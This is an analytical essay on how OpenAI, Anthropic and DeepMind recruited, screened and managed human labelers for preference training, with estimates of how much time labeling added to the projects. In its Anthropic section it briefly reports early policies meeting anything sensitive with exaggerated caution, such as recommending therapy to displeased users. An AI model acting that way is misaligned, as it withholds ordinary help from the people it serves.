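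The best-known labelers of the period, the Kenya-based employees of the outsourcing company Sama, should not be counted as preference labelers, because they labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse rather than comparing answers. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. According to MobileSyrup's summary of a TIME investigation, OpenAI confirmed that the work contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content that became part of ChatGPT. Such a tool is trained on examples marked as toxic or harmless, whereas a reward model is trained on people's preferences among several answers.

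Unusually, the contracts' prices became public. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, according to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 would buy 16,000 hours of work, quite possibly more than it took to label the whole training set for the 2020 summarization project. Sama may have worked fewer hours, because it canceled the work in February 2022, eight months early, after employees described how distressing the material was.

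OpenAI now has a permanent team for this kind of work. Its undated job posting *Program Manager, Human Data* lists a salary of $207,000 to $230,000, plus equity, for writing instructions, calibrating the people who train the models, checking their labels and dealing with outside vendors. In 2020, researchers did most of these tasks themselves, alongside their experiments.

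## How Anthropic and DeepMind organized the same work

In 2022, Anthropic and DeepMind published accounts of their own labeling operations. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, did not select labelers for agreement with its researchers. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, rejected three-quarters of the first candidates for one project, then used an easier test for the next. All three projects improved on their starting models.

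Anthropic and DeepMind both adopted a method that some of their researchers had already worked on at OpenAI. Of the eight people who wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown also co-wrote Anthropic's, and Geoffrey Irving co-wrote both of DeepMind's.

### Anthropic's spot-checks

To train a general assistant, Bai, Jones and colleagues had labelers chat with a 52-billion-parameter model (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). At each turn, the labeler wrote a message and chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In some conversations, labelers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others, known as red teaming, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply.

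Anthropic began with Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk who held the site's "Masters" qualification. It also tried the site's general and international workers, but their work looked considerably worse on spot-checks. About 20 people soon accounted for roughly 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed these workers' conversations for sophistication and variety, and kept the best writers on a "select" list. They guessed that good writers would also judge replies well, and writing was easier to check than labels. They hired more people through Upwork after similarly light vetting.

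The select group grew to about 30 workers, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80% to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons. They took on more work, and being paid by the task gave them a reason to keep conversations quick. The Upwork workers were paid by the hour, which Bai and colleagues found better for encouraging high-quality conversations. A larger group of Mechanical Turk workers mainly did red teaming, on a less regular schedule.

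Anthropic mostly let labelers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but gave them short instructions and a longer page of worked examples. These told them to check specific claims and to distrust web links, since the model had no internet access and often made them up. Labelers still often preferred replies with dead links. The researchers also talked to the select group daily on Slack, where they discussed hard cases and suggested things to try, such as asking the model why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta.

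The researchers tried to measure label quality by having labelers review each other's conversations. However, labelers who chose difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to tell apart, and the models kept changing. The researchers then considered judging labelers by their performance as reviewers, but this matched poorly with the researchers' own spot-checks.

The researchers later checked their own choices against the labelers' on about 320 comparisons, and the two groups agreed about 63% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.26, about half the level OpenAI reached in 2020. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did, even though it was trained on labelers'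 choices.

### Weekly rounds of fresh comparisons

Anthropic collected its data in three stages, each with better models in the chat window.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several replies (usually 16), as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | None |
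| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

The total of 162,000 excludes comparisons in which the labeler expressed only the weakest available preference. It is about two and a half times the size of OpenAI's 2020 summarization dataset.

The last stage ran for about five weeks. Roughly once a week, the researchers trained new reward models and policies on all the data collected so far and gave the new policies to the labelers. Bai and colleagues called this "online" training. No training run had to wait for labels, so the process was closer to OpenAI's batched collection than to the half-hour deadlines of 2019. Labelers supplied about 4,400 comparisons a week, or roughly 150 per person if the select group did nearly all the work.

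To find out whether fresh data helped, the researchers trained two policies with the same settings and total amount of data. One used 44,000 comparisons from the first stage, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Labelers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three stages. The later comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model was right on 74% of those from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

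In the red-teaming task, labelers always picked the worse reply, so the model could learn from the data what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request. Earlier policies reacted to almost anything sensitive with exaggerated caution, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers had tried asking for the less harmful reply, but labelers sometimes got confused when they had to provoke bad behavior and reward good behavior at the same time. The researchers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to collect new data in which labelers chose the best reply.

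### DeepMind's super raters

DeepMind's GopherCite, a version of the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher, answered factual questions and backed up each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, showed labelers a question and two answers with their quotations. Labelers, who could not look anything up, marked whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. They then chose the better answer and explained why in at least seven words. If only one answer was both plausible and supported, they were to choose it.

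These rules left less to personal taste than Anthropic's did, so it was more reasonable to test labelers against an answer key. DeepMind recruited through a crowdsourcing site, accepting only people in the UK who spoke English as a first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round, 100 people judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. To pass, they had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time on plausibility, on support and on overall preference, not counting ties. In that round 24 passed, and three more rounds brought the total to 113 "super raters", who supplied all the training data.

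A test this strict requires a lot of labeling. If the later rounds had the same pass rate, DeepMind tested about 470 people on 9,400 comparisons, equal to more than a quarter of the 33,242 in its final training set. Because the test had only 20 items, someone who agreed with the researchers' preferences 75% of the time in the long run would still pass the agreement part about 23% of the time.

Labelers also took a quiz of four easy examples whenever they joined a new experiment, with the correct answers explained afterwards. About 85% passed, and DeepMind discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than three right.

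DeepMind saved labor by having Gopher, rather than people, write demonstrations. The researchers gave it a few examples, had it generate tens of thousands of answers and asked labelers to pick out the good ones. They trained the first stage of the model on 5,151 of these. Writing that many by hand would have taken almost 1,300 hours at WebGPT's rate of 15 minutes each, though WebGPT's demonstrations also involved searching the web.

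Labelers rated GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of one set of short factual questions and 67% of a set that needed longer explanations. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, 59% of its answers met both standards, but only 22% were truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and labelers marked the answer as plausible and supported.

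The labelers' comments suggested that they knew such claims were not literally true. The researchers had asked them to judge whether the quotation was convincing evidence. The researchers had not anticipated cases like this or included them in their training data or quality checks, so an agreement test could not reveal the problem.

### Sparrow's separate rules

DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, was a chatbot that could search the web, built on a model with 70 billion parameters. Eight of the GopherCite paper's 11 authors also worked on it. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues describe Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). They recruited the same kind of people as labelers but used two lighter safeguards. Labelers first did five to ten practice tasks and saw the researchers' answers and explanations after each one. The researchers then mixed in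 questions with clear answers and kept data only from people who got at least 75% of them right.

In one task, labelers chose the best of two to five ways to continue a conversation. In the other, they received one of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then said whether it had.

The researchers tested whether several specific rules against harmful statements worked better than one general rule. They collected 1,078 conversations, about half aimed at a specific rule and half at the general one, and had two new labelers judge each conversation against every rule. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.37 when labelers judged whether a conversation broke the general rule, and 0.53 when the researchers combined their answers about the specific rules. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.29 to 0.46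 and 0.47 to 0.59, are close but do not overlap.

Specific rules also helped labelers find problems. People probing for general harm rarely thought of financial advice, even though their instructions listed it. But these general probers also found at least 19 conversations with kinds of harm that the specific rules did not cover.

A reward model that judged one rule at a time also needed less data. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, it scored the first as riskier 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model that judged harm in general. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. But the researchers trained the two models differently, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

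Glaese and colleagues were more cautious about exposing people to disturbing material. They ran two trials, with 20 and 100 labelers, before collecting red-teaming data at scale. They also limited data collection on sensitive rules and let people skip any task without penalty. In only 12 of 533 surveys after red teaming, labelers said the work had a worse effect on their well-being than similar work without harmful language. As a result of this caution, they had less data on rules against more harmful behavior, with 284 ratings for sexual aggression compared with 4,302 for claiming to have feelings or opinions. They thought the shortage partly explained why Sparrow had not improved on rules such as those against insults and stereotypes.

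Dividing the work created another weakness. Many of the people choosing the best reply had never done the task about rules, so they may have rewarded replies that broke the rules.

Labelers agreed on the best of three replies 67% of the time, which Glaese and colleagues considered fairly low. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.44 (alpha), the same as between two labelers on OpenAI's 2020 training data, although the two projects labeled different outputs and estimated chance differently.

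### How much screening a working system needed

| | Anthropic's assistant | GopherCite | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of workers | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Crowdsourcing site, UK graduates | Crowdsourcing site, UK graduates |
| Screening | Spot-checks of writing | 85% agreement with researchers on 20 comparisons | 75% on questions with clear answers |
| Instructions | Mostly the labelers' own judgment, with examples and advice on Slack | Definitions of "plausible" and "supported", and a rule for combining them | Practice tasks and 23 separate rules |
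| Checks | Spot-checks; agreement measured afterwards | Quiz before each new experiment | Comprehension checks; well-being surveys |
| Agreement | 63% between labelers and researchers, two replies | 85% required for entry | 67% between labelers, three replies |
| Volume | 162,000 comparisons | 33,242 comparisons | 49,861 new comparisons, 23,412 from GopherCite and 27,522 rule ratings |

Anthropic's experience suggests that a laboratory could train a useful assistant without testing its labelers' choices in advance, though it may have needed more labels as a result. Suppose researchers always prefer one kind of reply to another, and each labeler independently agrees with them with probability p. The number of labels needed to identify the researchers' preference with a given reliability is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)². At 63% agreement, a laboratory would need about 3.7 times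 as many labels as at 73%, OpenAI's estimate for its 2020 training set. This is only an illustration, because the two projects used different tasks and real labelers' mistakes are not independent.

Anthropic also started with a model that was much larger than the one OpenAI used in 2019 and already behaved somewhat like an assistant, so a labeler's careless choice was less likely to reward a useless response. Anthropic's labelers wrote the requests themselves and knew what they wanted, whereas InstructGPT's labelers often had to guess what a customer meant. Because of these differences, Anthropic's experience does not show that OpenAI could have skipped screening in 2019.

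Who evaluated a system also matters. Anthropic's labelers preferred its final model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but they came from the same workforce that had trained the model. A better sign is that Anthropic's reward model chose correctly on 86% of test comparisons the company had prepared earlier, while people in another team's study averaged 75%. To evaluate GopherCite's longer answers, DeepMind used labelers who had not supplied any training data.

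The clearest failures in these projects came from the questions and instructions researchers gave labelers, and stricter hiring would have done little to prevent them. Anthropic's labelers chose the more harmful reply because they were told to, and GopherCite's labelers accepted the Red Bull slogan as evidence under a definition that seemed to allow it. Sparrow offers the most direct evidence that changing the question can help, since agreement rose when labelers judged specific rules. A laboratory short of time would probably have gained more from trying its questions on a few people than from raising the pass mark for labelers, though none of the three projects compared the two.

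Labelers still needed supervision after light screening. At Anthropic, Jackson Kernion led labeler evaluation and management, with help from Ben Mann, who also led development of the chat interface. For DeepMind's GopherCite, five researchers designed and built the labeling websites, two led the quality checks, and others supplied answer keys.

### From start to usable labels

Anthropic was founded in 2021 and published its paper in April 2022, so it took less than 16 months to set up the company, build the interface, find labelers, collect 162,000 comparisons and train the models. Labeling must have started well before the paper came out, because Anthropic had already used crowdworkers to compare models for a paper in 2021. At the pace of the last five weeks of collection, the first 140,000 comparisons would have taken about 32 weeks. Anthropic may have collected them faster, since many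 came from the larger red-teaming group.

Labeling and research also overlapped. Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments on data from the first two stages while labelers were still producing the third. DeepMind could start with the 24 people who passed the first test and add more super raters as the project went on.

DeepMind published the GopherCite paper in March 2022 and the Sparrow paper in September. The Sparrow team started with 23,412 comparisons from the GopherCite project. Anthropic also reused its earlier work. *Constitutional AI*, published that December, used human labels for helpfulness and a model's judgments for harmlessness.

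## How much calendar time the workforce added

The labelers probably needed only weeks to judge the outputs for each of OpenAI's projects. The total delay could have been longer, because the researchers also had to find and train people, wait between rounds and, after 2019, start again with a different way of working. The estimates below range from a few weeks to about six months per project. Much of the arithmetic uses assumed figures, which are marked where they appear.

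### Time worked and time added

The delay caused by a workforce is the difference between the project's actual finish date and the date it would have finished if good labels had been available as soon as the researchers asked for them. This delay is usually shorter than the time the labelers worked. Suppose labelers need 10 weeks for a batch, the researchers need 8 weeks to write the training software over the same period, and training can't start without both. Labeling then adds 2 weeks. If the software takes 12 weeks, labeling adds nothing. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, and only the steps on it affect the finish date.

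The online system of 2019 worked this way on a scale of hours. In the earlier illustration of a run that starts with 10,000 labels and ends with 60,000, labelers have to supply about 21,900 labels during the first quarter of training. At 5,000 an hour, the rate in Scale AI's account, this takes 4.4 hours. The labels arrive in time if the computers need six hours for that quarter, but training pauses for 1.4 hours if the computers need only three.

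Batched collection leaves less room for overlap. Researchers can't fit a reward model to labels that haven't arrived, and labelers can't judge the outputs of a policy that doesn't exist yet. A simple model of the labeling chain is

total time = setup + (labels × minutes per label) / (labelers × minutes each works per week) + rounds × turnaround

with every term in weeks. Setup covers hiring, writing instructions and training people. Turnaround is the time in each round when the researchers are preparing outputs for the labelers or checking what came back. The total is the most that labeling could have added, since researchers may have had other work to do in the same weeks.

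### Twelve hours or seven weeks

With a large vendor, the middle term is very small. At 5,000 labels an hour, 60,000 labels take 12 hours. OpenAI trained ten summarization models on human labels in 2019. If the models shared no labels, they would have used 450,000, which would take 90 hours at the same rate.

Assuming a labeler takes three minutes to read a post and four summaries, producing 5,000 labels an hour would require 250 people working at once. The researchers would have struggled to train that many people themselves or discuss hard cases with them.

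Stiennon and colleagues reported "thousands of labeler hours" for the 2020 project. If that means 3,000 to 6,000 hours, or roughly three to six minutes per comparison, twenty people working 40 hours a week would finish in about 4 to 7.5 weeks. The number of people and their weekly hours are also guesses, and they affect the result as much as the total does.

| Assumed workforce | Hours per week | Weeks for 3,000 hours | Weeks for 6,000 hours |
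|---|---|---|---|
| 36 people at 40 hours | 1,440 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 20 people at 40 hours | 800 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| 20 people at 20 hours | 400 | 7.5 | 15 |

The first row uses the number of contractors thanked in the paper. They may not all have worked at the same time, since OpenAI hired and dismissed people during the project.

Setup and turnaround can easily take longer than the labeling. The researchers trained reward models at four stages, so there were at least four rounds. With 20 full-time people, 4 weeks of setup and half a week for each turnaround, the total is about 10 weeks at the low end. With 12 weeks of setup, 6,000 hours of labeling and two-week turnarounds, it is 27.5 weeks. Judging summaries accounts for 38% of the shorter total and 27% of the longer one. Doubling the number of labelers would therefore have saved only two to four weeks, even if the new people had needed no training.

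### How long it takes to get started

Setup time is the hardest part to estimate. In an undated announcement of its Rapid service, Scale AI promised that customers could set up a project in minutes, receive their first data within hours and reach production volumes within days, without lengthy contract negotiations.

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a much slower process. The buyer has to find a vendor with available workers, sign a contract and agree on detailed instructions. Vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead. Under a typical contract, the vendor then delivers preference data in weekly batches over six weeks. The first batches mostly help the two sides work out what they want, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. According to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, buyers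 throw out much of the early data in a typical contract of about $500,000.

If a buyer waits 2 to 8 weeks for a place in the vendor's schedule (an assumption) and then another 4 or 5 weeks for useful data, getting started takes 6 to 13 weeks. That is in line with the upper half of the 4 to 12 weeks assumed above.

The two accounts differ so much partly because Scale's promise is about the first labels, while Lambert's account is about the first labels that improve a model. OpenAI's experience in 2019 shows that the first can come long before the second, since labels arrived within half an hour and the summaries were still poor.

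Lambert also describes a later, busier market, in which vendors favor customers with large budgets and influential brands, so OpenAI probably had a shorter wait than most. It could also hire freelancers through Upwork without waiting for a vendor. But it had to work out for itself how to instruct and train labelers, while later teams could start from its published InstructGPT instructions, which Lambert cites as a popular example.

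Sometimes the researchers cause the delay. Lambert warns that a buyer usually can't postpone delivery when its model is late. A team without working training software may have to keep collecting judgments of a model it has little faith in, and data it can't use promptly tends to become outdated. In such a project, the labels arrive before the team can use them, so hiring labelers faster would not finish the project sooner.

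### What the dates allow

Six dated events give some limits on how long the work took.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2019 | OpenAI publishes its work on style and summarization | |
| 2 September 2020 | OpenAI publishes the second summarization project | 50 weeks |
| January 2021 | OpenAI deploys an early InstructGPT model, trained only on demonstrations | 17 to 21 weeks |
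| October 2021 | Other researchers publish T0, a model later compared with InstructGPT | About 9 months |
| 27 January 2022 | OpenAI announces InstructGPT | 3 to 4 months |
| March 2022 | OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper | 5 weeks or more |

The first interval probably contains all the labeling for the 2020 project. In their September 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they planned to collect labels in batches, which suggests they had not yet begun. So the team probably hired labelers, built a website, went through four rounds of labeling, evaluated the models and wrote the paper in about 50 weeks. The labeling chain estimated above would fill between a fifth and just over half of that time. The interval could be somewhat too short, because the 2019 experiments must have ended before the paper came out, and the team may have started preparing for the next project by then.

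InstructGPT's start date is less clear. In its announcement of 27 January 2022, OpenAI wrote that the models had been in beta in its API for "more than a year", and added in a footnote that it had deployed an earlier version in January 2021. If both statements are exact, the beta began between 1 and 26 January 2021.

In *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, Andresen (2022) summarized a talk in which Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper, described how the project began. He said the team had been studying human feedback "as just a research direction for a while" before OpenAI commercialized GPT-3. When the company was about to launch the API, a colleague suggested making the models easier to use. The team put much more effort into the idea after early experiments with reinforcement learning showed "signs of life". OpenAI opened the API in June 2020, so about seven months passed between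 the suggestion and the first deployed model.

Those seven months overlap with the end of the summarization project, so they shouldn't all be counted as time spent waiting for labelers. Andresen doesn't mention a wait in the summary, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because Ouyang was speaking about two years later at an event held by Scale AI, which had recruited some of the labelers.

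Most of the rankings must date from after January 2021. Ouyang and colleagues took 26,584 of their 33,207 ranked training prompts (80%) from customers, and used only prompts typed into the model version deployed that month. Labelers couldn't rank answers to these prompts until customers had written them, and more labelers would not have made the prompts arrive sooner. The researchers also took at most 200 prompts from each customer, so they needed at least 133 customers. For most of the project, OpenAI was admitting API customers from a waiting list.

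The labelers probably had time to spare. Forty people working 40-hour weeks supply 1,600 hours a week. Assuming a ranking took 10 to 20 minutes and a demonstration 5 to 10, the published dataset, including the part set aside for checking, needed between 9,700 and 19,400 hours, which the full team could have finished in 6 to 12 weeks. A full year of their work would come to about 83,000 hours, or more than an hour and a half for every ranked prompt. The team was probably either smaller for part of the year or spending much of its time on evaluations, discarded labels and other projects.

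T0, a model trained on academic datasets to follow instructions, helps to date the end of the research. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from T0's data to compare the result with InstructGPT. They could hardly have done this before T0 came out in October 2021, so they were still running experiments at least nine months after the first deployment. The March paper's date adds little, since OpenAI had already announced the main results in January.

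### The case that labelers cost many months

By September 2019, OpenAI had software that could train a policy on human judgments and a vendor that could supply 60,000 of them in half a day, but its models still couldn't produce good summaries. Ziegler and colleagues believed data quality was the limiting factor, and the next team responded by hiring and training its own labelers. On this reading, most of the 50 weeks between the two teams' papers went to fixing a problem with the workforce.

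Model size alone doesn't explain the improvement, although the models also got bigger. The 2019 model had 774 million parameters, and the smaller of the two main models in 2020 had 1.3 billion. After this smaller model was trained on the new labels, labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Labelers judged these results too, but by then they agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

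Labeling also took up the researchers' time, which is easy to miss when looking only for waits. A researcher who is comparing summaries or holding office hours for labelers can't write training code at the same time, even if the project plan shows the two jobs in parallel. Stiennon and colleagues gave no figure for this time. If six researchers worked on the project for 50 weeks and each spent a quarter of that time on labelers, they could have done the rest of their work in 37.5 weeks. The saving of 12.5 weeks is an upper limit for this example, because research rarely divides so neatly among people.

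Bad labels caused longer delays when labeling and training were done in repeated rounds, because a poor batch could spoil the reward model, the policy trained against it and the outputs sent out for the next batch. The time lost would include the original labeling, the training and the second attempt.

### The case that labelers cost little

One 2019 experiment suggests that the labelers were only part of the problem. In it, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model that had first learned to imitate human-written summaries. They used 60,000 labels from the same vendor for each kind of text, as with the main models.

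| Result | Main model | Model that first imitated human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Copied whole sentences, Reddit | 71% | 6% |
| Copied whole sentences, news | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries, Reddit | 26 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries, news | 29 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Changing the starting point for training removed most of the copying without any change in the workforce. But the new model's paraphrases were often wrong, and labelers preferred the copying model 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% on news. Careful labelers might well have made the same choice. OpenAI may have needed a model that could paraphrase accurately, which better management of labelers could not have produced on its own.

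The team was still changing its models while labelers worked. In the first stage of the 2020 project, all the machine-written summaries came from a model with 750 million parameters, about the size of the 2019 model. The second stage included summaries from models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. These two stages supplied about 65% of the final comparisons. None of those comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the researchers could keep working on that part of the system while labelers made them.

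Reinforcement learning had difficulties of its own. In 2019 the researchers tried several times to combine the reward model and the policy in one network, hoping that each would help the other. This failed because the policy learned from two million outputs and the reward model from at most 60,000 labels, so the reward model overfitted when they tried to train both well. In 2020 they used separate networks for the policy and the value function, which predicts the reward while the policy is still writing. This clearly worked better than the shared network they had used in 2019. They also found that storing the models' parameters at higher numerical precision improved reinforcement learning.

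Computing also took time. Reinforcement learning for the largest policy used 320 GPU-days, which would be ten days on 32 GPUs. Stiennon and colleagues also spent some of the year exploring, and thought that someone could probably reproduce their results with a simpler, more systematic approach. Instant labels would have let them try ideas faster, but they would still have had to work out which ideas to try.

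The evidence of parallel work is stronger for InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues first tried increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but the reading scores never fully recovered and the reward fell. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning worked better. The team could do much of this work with labels they already had, using the reward model and automatic tests to check the results.

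According to OpenAI's announcement, the models it deployed in January 2022 used the same human feedback data as those in the paper but a slightly different training method, so the researchers had kept changing the method without needing a new dataset.

Demonstrations were also easier to schedule than comparisons. Lambert explains that comparisons work best when the outputs come from the model being trained or a closely related one, while people can write demonstrations before that model exists. OpenAI's labelers could therefore write prompts and answers while the researchers prepared to train on them.

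### Estimates for each project

Neither case is complete, because nobody trained the 2019 model on carefully supervised labels or the 2020 models on hurried ones. The workforce's effect therefore can't be cleanly separated from the effects of everything else that changed. The 61% result makes it hard to dismiss the labelers' part in the summarization delay. For InstructGPT, the case for a shorter delay is more convincing, because OpenAI already knew how to run a labeling team, had kept some of the same people and had to wait for customers' prompts anyway.

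The ranges below come from the time model, with different assumptions about how much of the labeling lay on the critical path.

- **2019.** Labelers first rated outputs from 1 to 10 and later chose the best of four, so OpenAI and Scale had to set up the task at least twice. The range assumes one to six weeks for each setup, and up to four more weeks lost to pauses and bad labels.
- **2020.** At the low end, hiring and the first two stages ran alongside other necessary work, and the researchers waited only for the last 35% of the comparisons. That comes to about two weeks, including two half-week turnarounds. At the high end, the whole 27.5-week chain delayed the project.
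- **InstructGPT.** The low end allows two weeks of waiting for the first demonstrations and two for the first rankings. The high end adds 12 weeks of setup, 12 weeks of labeling and two rounds with two-week turnarounds, for a total of 28 weeks.

| Project | Time spent judging or writing | Calendar time added | Confidence in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and summarization, 2019 | About 12 hours per 60,000 labels | 2 weeks to 4 months | Very low |
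| Summarization, 2020 | 4 to 7.5 weeks | 2 weeks to 6 months | Moderate |
| InstructGPT | 6 to 12 weeks | 1 to 6 months | Low |

OpenAI has not published intermediate dates for the book summaries, WebGPT or the ten months between InstructGPT and ChatGPT, so the table leaves out all three. Adding the ranges would count some time twice, because work on InstructGPT began before the 2020 summarization paper appeared.

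Reasonable middle guesses are that the workforce added about three months to the 2020 project and two to InstructGPT, though either could easily be off by a factor of two. The delay could be close to the full 50 weeks if better labels in 2019 would have made the second summarization project unnecessary, but that seems unlikely given how much else the researchers changed. A much safer conclusion is that setup, supervision and rework took OpenAI more calendar time than the judging itself, at least on the two summarization projects.

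## What faster researchers could have shortened while people did the labeling

The labeling workforce may have added about three months to OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, and part of that time went to jobs the researchers did themselves, such as writing instructions and checking labels. Automated researchers, meaning AI systems that do a human researcher's work much faster, would have shortened those jobs. But if people still had to make every judgment, recruits would have been just as slow to answer messages, and a labeler would still have needed several minutes to read a Reddit post and compare two summaries.

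### Sorting the steps

| What sets the pace | Steps | What would shorten them |
|---|---|---|
| How fast researchers work | Drafting instructions, building the labeling website, grading trial tasks, answering questions, spotting bad labels, analyzing results | Faster researchers |
| How many hours of reading people can supply | Reading and judging outputs, writing demonstrations | More labelers, or fewer labels |
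| A minimum delay | Signing contracts, waiting for recruits to reply, learning the task, finding out that the instructions were wrong | Starting earlier, or keeping trained people between projects |

Some jobs belong in more than one row. A researcher grades the screening test, but only after the recruit has finished it. The 2020 researchers worked out their instructions partly by arguing over summaries with early labelers. An automated researcher might have done its share in an afternoon, but it would still have had to wait for the labelers.

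The delay in finding out that instructions are wrong may be the hardest to remove. Labelers had to try answering InstructGPT's question about potential harm before the researchers could see that it did not work. Faster researchers could still have kept the trial short by reading every label and comment as it came in. Ten people who take five minutes per comparison produce 960 comparisons in an eight-hour day, which is probably enough to expose a confusing question. A full batch could take weeks.

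Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, sorts present-day AI research in a similar way in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It lists more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). It splits a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times, which is a good reason to separate grading a test from waiting for someone to take it. It also notes that automated researchers may not need to do everything human researchers do. For example, they might not write memos if they can communicate another way. They would still need to write labeling instructions, because the labelers are people and have to read them.

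### How much faster the project would run

If a share f of a project's time speeds up by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If the work that takes 60% of a project's time becomes ten times as fast, the whole project runs 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers could only raise this to 2.5, because the other 40% of the original time would remain.

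| Share that speeds up (f) | Researchers 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |

Over most of this range, the overall speedup depends much more on f, the share of project time that faster researchers could shorten, than on s, how many times as fast they work. At f = 0.6, raising s from 10 to 100 adds little compared with raising f to 0.8, for example by collecting fewer labels.

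OpenAI has not published anything that would determine f, but the earlier estimates for the 2020 project allow a rough estimate. The next table assumes that researchers' work took up half of the setup time and all of the turnaround between rounds, and that automated researchers would do this work ten times as fast. Counting all of the turnaround overstates the time they would save, since some of it was computing time.

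| Part of the labeling chain | Short estimate, before and after (weeks) | Long estimate, before and after (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, researchers' work | 2 → 0.2 | 6 → 0.6 |
| Setup, waiting and learning | 2 → 2 | 6 → 6 |
| Judging | 3.8 → 3.8 | 7.5 → 7.5 |
| Turnaround | 2 → 0.2 | 8 → 0.8 |
| Total | 9.8 → 6.2 | 27.5 → 14.9 |

Here f is 0.41 in the short estimate and 0.51 in the long one, and the chain runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast.

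Faster researchers could have shortened the whole project more, because much of the work didn't involve labelers. OpenAI published its two summarization papers 50 weeks apart. In the long estimate, people spend 13.5 of those weeks judging, waiting or learning. Assuming another 6.5 weeks for computing and other fixed delays, f is 0.6 and the project would take 23 weeks. In the short estimate, the labelers' part takes 5.8 weeks. Assuming 4.2 weeks of other fixed delays, f is 0.8 and the project would take 14 weeks.

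These figures assume the steps happened one after another, but some overlapped, and the formula can be badly wrong when they do. In the earlier example, 12 weeks of software work ran alongside 10 weeks of labeling. The software alone originally set the finish date, so f appears to be 1 and the formula gives a tenfold speedup. But even with faster software work, labeling still takes 10 weeks, so the project finishes only 2 weeks sooner. InstructGPT would probably have been affected most, since its researchers seem to have done much of their work while labelers were ranking outputs and customers were still writing prompts.

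### Fewer labels and fewer failed rounds

Better decisions about what to label could have reduced how much labelers had to read. The simplest option was to collect less data. Stopping at half the final dataset in 2020 would have lowered the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points and saved two to four weeks of judging. Researchers who could analyze each batch as soon as it arrived would have seen this trade-off early enough to act on it.

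A more recent experiment got more from fewer judgments by collecting more detail in each one. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained small models to write short stories and plans for alignment experiments, using rewards from a grading model. At intervals, an expert wrote detailed critiques of the latest outputs, and the researchers used them to retrain the grader. On the plans, this did as well as having the expert score every output, with a tenth as many expert judgments. On the stories, matching that result took a third as many judgments, while a twentieth as many gave about 80% of the improvement.

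OpenAI could not have expected savings of that size in 2020, because it was already using a reward model and Ye and Benton measured their savings against a method without one. Their expert was also a stronger AI model, which can write a long critique in seconds. If a person needed three times as long to write a critique as to make a comparison, collecting a third as many critiques would save no time.

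Ye and Benton also tried two ways of choosing which outputs the expert should critique. They picked either the outputs on which the grader's repeated scores varied most or those on which the grader disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced a better grader than picking at random. But they tested only graders that learned from a handful of examples in a prompt, so the result is weak evidence about datasets of thousands of comparisons.

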